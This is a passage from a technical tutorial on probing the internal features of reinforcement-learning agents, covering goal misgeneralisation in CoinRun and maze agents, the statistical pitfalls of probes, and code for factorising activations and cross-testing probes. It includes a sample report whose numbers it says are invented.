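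Dumas and colleagues ran into this problem. They mostly studied an agent with separate extractors for its policy and value estimate. In late layers of the value network, their probe found directions that resembled the value. This is a useful check of the method, but the value must be easy to find there because the value head computes it from those layers. In the policy network, the probe found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Lowering the weight of the second term didn't help much. However, they report that a supervised probe trained on the value head's outputs did find the value in the policy network.

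The evidence for all of this is visual. Dumas and colleagues report no quantitative measure of how closely their probes match the agent's value estimate or the reward it later collected. They also trained agents with a shared extractor, in which the value loss also shapes the policy's features, but did not inspect those agents. Pong was also a difficult choice because the agent's value estimate stayed nearly even until the ball had passed a player.

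In notes, team member Klassert suggests other rules for single-player games. One is that the current value should equal the next reward plus the discounted value one step later. This rule uses the game's rewards, so it isn't fully label-free. Like the MLP probes described earlier, the probe might also compute a value that the policy network never computed.

### From a pattern to a tested claim

These methods are most useful for suggesting what to label. For the maze game, the code below factorises the third convolution's maps and lists the frames in which each pattern is strongest. The maps were collected earlier with a hook and saved as one array.

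```python
from sklearn.decomposition import NMF

A = maps.transpose(0, 2, 3, 1).reshape(-1, 64)   # places x channels
nmf = NMF(n_components=8, init="nndsvda", max_iter=500)
S = nmf.fit_transform(A).reshape(len(maps), 49, 8)
strength = S.max(axis=1)                         # frames x patterns
top = np.argsort(-strength, axis=0)[:200]        # strongest frames first
```

Many of the frames that activate a pattern most strongly will be close together in the same episode, so the researcher should look at only one per episode. Frames that activate it moderately are also worth checking, because a pattern that responds most strongly to keys may respond weakly to many other things.

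Suppose one pattern seems to detect the key. To test this, the researcher defines a label that the simulator can compute, such as "the key is within this patch", and collects frames from levels not used in the search. If the pattern does detect the key, its strength alone should predict the label on these frames. Comparing it with a linear probe trained on the labels using all 64 channels shows how much information about the key lies outside the pattern. Running the same search on a random encoder shows whether the pattern depends on training.

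Testing on new levels is essential because a search over many latents can turn up a high score by chance. If 2,000 latents are unrelated to a yes-or-no label and a researcher tests them all on 100 independent frames with balanced classes, the best one will be right about 67 per cent of the time. On new frames, its accuracy will fall to about 50 per cent.

Researchers can also correct a pattern's name by testing it on new levels. The CoinRun pattern for coins would have produced false alarms whenever the agent ran right at full speed, and scoring it separately at each screen position would have traced them to the velocity square. Once a pattern passes this test, researchers can remove it from the network, as in the blindness experiments, and check whether the agent fails where the named object matters and plays normally elsewhere.

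## What probes can say about an agent's goal

Someone who inferred the CoinRun agent's goal from its coin detector, described in the previous section, would be wrong, because the agent does not seek the coin. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the far end, and the coin usually raises the agent's value estimate. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only by accident.

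### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The agents' policy and value heads share an IMPALA-style feature extractor without memory. When the coin was in a random accessible place, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead.

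In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment while testing their company's own remedy. Over 50,000 levels, their standard agent got the moved coin only slightly more often than a policy that just cycles through three rightward moves (59.13 per cent against 55.50 per cent). The gap is too large to be chance, but the trained agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain it. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

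As a baseline, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agents were less likely to miss a visible coin and still reach the end than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have some effect on the policy. But this would also happen if agents got stuck when they saw a coin in an odd place.

Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

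The policy and the value estimate also generalised differently. Across 950 images, the value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and adding a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the value peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value estimate is therefore higher when the agent is at the wall, while the policy keeps moving the agent right. A researcher who found an end-wall feature in the shared extractor and saw its large effect on the value might have predicted that the agent would stop there.

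### Looking for the coin inside the network

The first internal evidence came from maps of the pixels that most affect the value estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but Langosco and colleagues point out that the coin might still matter somewhat.

Members of the same team also applied the factorisation and attribution tools from the earlier CoinRun study to that study's agent. When the coin was moved, it generally no longer had a positive attribution. In the new levels, coins appeared in several patterns instead of one, and some of these patterns also included buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team considered these results somewhat inconclusive.

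A researcher from the earlier study agreed about the agent's behaviour but raised several problems with the internal evidence. The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the new levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. The new frames therefore differed from the training frames in more than the coin's position.

The team also used the new frames both to choose the patterns and to compute the attributions. If the coin pattern still existed but affected the value less, the factorisation might not have selected it. Choosing the patterns on ordinary frames and then measuring them on the new ones would avoid this problem.

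Even a real drop in attribution has two possible causes. Attribution is roughly the activation multiplied by its average effect on the value. If a coin pattern has an activation of 2 and an effect of 0.5, its attribution is about 1. That could fall to 0.5 because the layers below respond less to the coin (1 × 0.5) or because the layers above give it less weight (2 × 0.25). Reporting activation and effect separately would show which changed.

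The last problem is that naming a pattern from the frames that activate it most strongly can be misleading. Suppose a pattern has an activation of 1.0 for any platform and 1.2 for a platform with a coin on it. If 350 of 35,000 frames show such a coin, the 200 strongest frames will all contain coins. Those frames would suggest the name "coin detector", even though the pattern is active at every platform and the coin contributes only a sixth of the activation when it is present. This happened in the earlier study, where one pattern's strongest examples all showed buzzsaws, although it often responded to platforms without any. Rendering the same frames with and without the coin directly measures how much the coin contributes.

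### From "decodable" to "wants"

"The coin is decodable, therefore the agent wants the coin" skips several steps.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the CoinRun agents show |
|---|---|---|
| The features encode the coin | A probe beats its baselines on new levels | A coin pattern in ordinary levels, mixed patterns when the coin moves |
| The coin affects the value | The value changes when only the coin changes | Usually positive attribution in the earlier agent, no discernible effect in the later one |
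| The coin affects the policy | The actions change when only the coin changes | Perhaps a small effect |
| The agent seeks the coin | It goes to the coin when that requires different actions | It usually runs past |

The fourth claim would not follow even if the third were true. The CoinRun agent uses its buzzsaw detector to avoid buzzsaws, and an agent could use a coin detector just to time its last jump.

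A probe fitted on ordinary levels can't even show that it has found the coin. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the coin is in view in frame $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the end wall is. If the two always appear together, then for any probe $q$ and any loss $\ell$,

$$\sum_i \ell\big(q(z_i), c_i\big) = \sum_i \ell\big(q(z_i), e_i\big).$$

The "coin probe" and the "wall probe" are the same probe, with the same weights, accuracy and selectivity. Using more frames of this kind or a larger probe won't distinguish the two interpretations. Intervening along the probe's direction won't either, because the direction is the same under both names.

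The features may distinguish the coin from the wall even if a probe fitted on ordinary levels does not. Suppose one feature is 1 when the coin is in view and another is 1 when the wall is. In ordinary levels, where the two appear together, a ridge probe with a light penalty gives each feature a weight of about 0.5, so its output is close to 1 at the end of the level and 0 elsewhere. If the coin is moved to the middle of the level, the output is about 0.5 when either the coin or the wall is in view alone. Fitting a probe that separates them requires frames with only the coin, only the wall, both, and neither.

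Behavioural tests need the same care, since an agent with either goal will move right when the coin is further along its path. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) evaluates agents separately on "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and its proxy require different behaviour. It also scores the agents on the proxy goal, which it never uses for training, and on non-distinguishing levels. An agent that does well on both of these measures but badly on the intended goal on distinguishing levels is pursuing the proxy competently. In CoinRun, a good distinguishing level has the coin behind the agent or up on a side platform.

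An agent can have more than two candidate goals, and its behaviour may fit a mixture of them. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. The maze agent described earlier was also trained with such a region, which may be another reason edits to its cheese channels only partly controlled it.

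### Whether a goal is something a probe could find

Langosco and colleagues define an agent's goal through its behaviour. They compare two explanations of a route $\tau$, one in which the agent pursues some reward $R$ and one in which it follows a fixed rule $d$ with no goal:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

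where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or rule. If the first number is larger and the agent earns little of the intended reward, it has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this test classified routes to the goal's old location as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. Routes that wandered at random until they met a memorised path got 0.07. The routes were constructed by hand, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger games.

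Behaviour alone identifies a goal only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the observer sees everything, can design new environments, and studies an agent that acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Real agents also make mistakes about their surroundings, so the paper evaluates behaviour against both the facts and what the agent's internal states encode. Probes can show whether an agent that runs past the coin has what Allchin calls a perception gap or encodes the coin and runs past it anyway.

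*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that probes cannot recognise a goal because too many different networks can realise it. In its experiments, up to 1,000 small linear networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and neither linear nor nonlinear probes could predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against the probes discussed here, which predict properties of a situation from one agent's activations, but it gives reason to doubt that a general "goal probe" could work across separately trained agents.

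### Goals that persist through training

The most systematic evidence on how PPO agents acquire goals comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents search 8 × 8 mazes for an object with a given shape and colour. They use Stable-Baselines3's default network for images, a shared Nature CNN with linear heads. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object. This gave 108 agents, including the original 12. Another 190 agents had distractor objects in some of their training mazes. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

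They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes. Nothing in training determines these choices, but they were fairly consistent. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object on three-quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

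Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, although this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite tendency in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. Different networks and drawings may explain the difference, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in another game.

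Agents also kept their early goals after later training. Those trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still sought blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger, and their preference for the new feature stayed weak.

In Brown and Young's model, each feature has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. In a simplified version, training raises the weights of the current goal's features equally until the goal's value is 1.

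| Feature | Red diamond only | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, a red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. The second stage only has to add the missing 0.5, half of which goes to red. The agent therefore ends up with a lower weight for crosses than for diamonds, even though crosses were its most recent goal.

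The full model also lets features differ in strength and affect one another. Its prediction error on held-out training histories was 0.153, compared with 0.207 for a version that uses only the last goal and 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that ignores the order of the goals had an error of 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation, though it does have real effects. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one seed.

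The weights in this model are called latent variables, but they come entirely from the agents' choices. Brown and Young report no measurements of the networks' activations, so it remains open whether internal measurements could add anything to the behavioural tests. Probing the untrained extractor for each shape and colour could show whether crosses are easier to decode than diamonds, which might explain why crosses become stronger goals. Probing the agents after the second stage could also show whether an old goal that loses its influence disappears from the features or remains there unused.

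### When a probe fails on new levels

If a coin probe does well on ordinary levels but badly once the coin moves, the extractor may be representing a coin in mid-level with different features from a coin at the end. The CoinRun patterns that mixed coins with other objects hint at this. Alternatively, the extractor may represent coins the same way everywhere, and the probe may have learned to detect something correlated with the coin, such as the end wall. This resembles the visitation problem, except that here the level design creates the correlation.

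To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher first has to refit the probe on the new levels and test it on held-out new levels. The coin's position must be independent of the wall in all of these levels. If the refitted probe succeeds, the features encode the coin's position, but that is true under both explanations, so the researcher also has to test the refitted probe on the old levels.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Old probe used a correlate | Extractor changed its code | No usable coin information in new levels |
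|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old levels | Old levels | high | high | high |
| Old levels | New levels | low | low | low |
| New levels | New levels | high | high | low |
| New levels | Old levels | high | low | low |

The bottom row distinguishes between the first two explanations. The refitted probe can't rely on the wall, so if it also finds coins in the old levels, the feature extractor must use a shared code for the coin in both sets of levels. Fitting one probe on all the levels would not show this, because that probe could combine two separate codes.

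The function below runs all four tests, using `probe_score` and the level split from the earlier fitting code. Old and new levels need different level numbers.

```python
def cross_test(X, y, part, new):         # new: True for new-level frames
    scores = {}
    for fit_new in (False, True):
        for test_new in (False, True):
            use = np.where(part == "test", new == test_new, new == fit_new)
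            scores[fit_new, test_new] = probe_score(X[use], y[use], part[use])
    return scores
```

The coin may be in view more often in one set of levels than in the other, so the researcher should convert each accuracy to recovery before comparing them. Both sets also need enough levels, or a refitted probe may do poorly only because it had too little data. A new background can shift all the features by a constant amount, which looks like a change in how the network encodes the coin. Refitting only the old probe's bias on the new levels is a quick way to check for such a shift.

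If the refit fails, the extractor may never have encoded the coin, or it may encode the coin only at the end of a level. To distinguish these cases, one can render old-level frames with and without the coin and train a new probe on $z$ to tell the two versions apart. If the probe succeeds on held-out levels, the extractor encodes the coin in the old levels.

### A model report

The example below uses invented numbers to report one finding about the maze game. In training, the key was always somewhere in the top-right region of the nine. In the "new" mazes, it can be anywhere outside that region.

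| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Agents | Five PPO agents from different seeds; shared Nature CNN, linear heads |
| Property | Whether the key is to the agent's left, from the simulator's coordinates |
| Layer | The 512 features $z$ that both heads read |
| Data | On-policy play with bursts of random actions; 500 familiar and 500 new mazes, none used to train the agents; split by maze |
| Probe | Logistic regression, penalty tuned on validation mazes |
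| Recovery, familiar mazes | 0.71 (standard deviation across agents 0.05) |
| Baselines, familiar mazes | Random encoder 0.44, raw pixels 0.38, agent's outputs 0.52 |
| Recovery, new mazes | Original probe 0.22, refitted probe 0.66; refitted probe on familiar mazes 0.64 |
| Intervention | Swapping the decoded side between matched frames at junctions gave the predicted action in 41% of familiar mazes (random directions 6%) and 9% of new ones (random directions 6%) |
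| Behaviour, new mazes | Agents reached the key in 35% of episodes, compared with 31% when it was invisible; in 58% they went to the top right region and stayed there |
| Not tested | Several keys, other maze sizes, other textures, separate extractors |

Training made the key's side easier to decode from these agents' features. The original probe relied partly on something correlated with that side, but a refitted probe found an encoding that works in both sets of mazes. The policy uses the key's side at junctions when the key is in the top right region, but there is little sign that it does so elsewhere. In new mazes, the agents' behaviour fits "go to the top right" better than "find the key".
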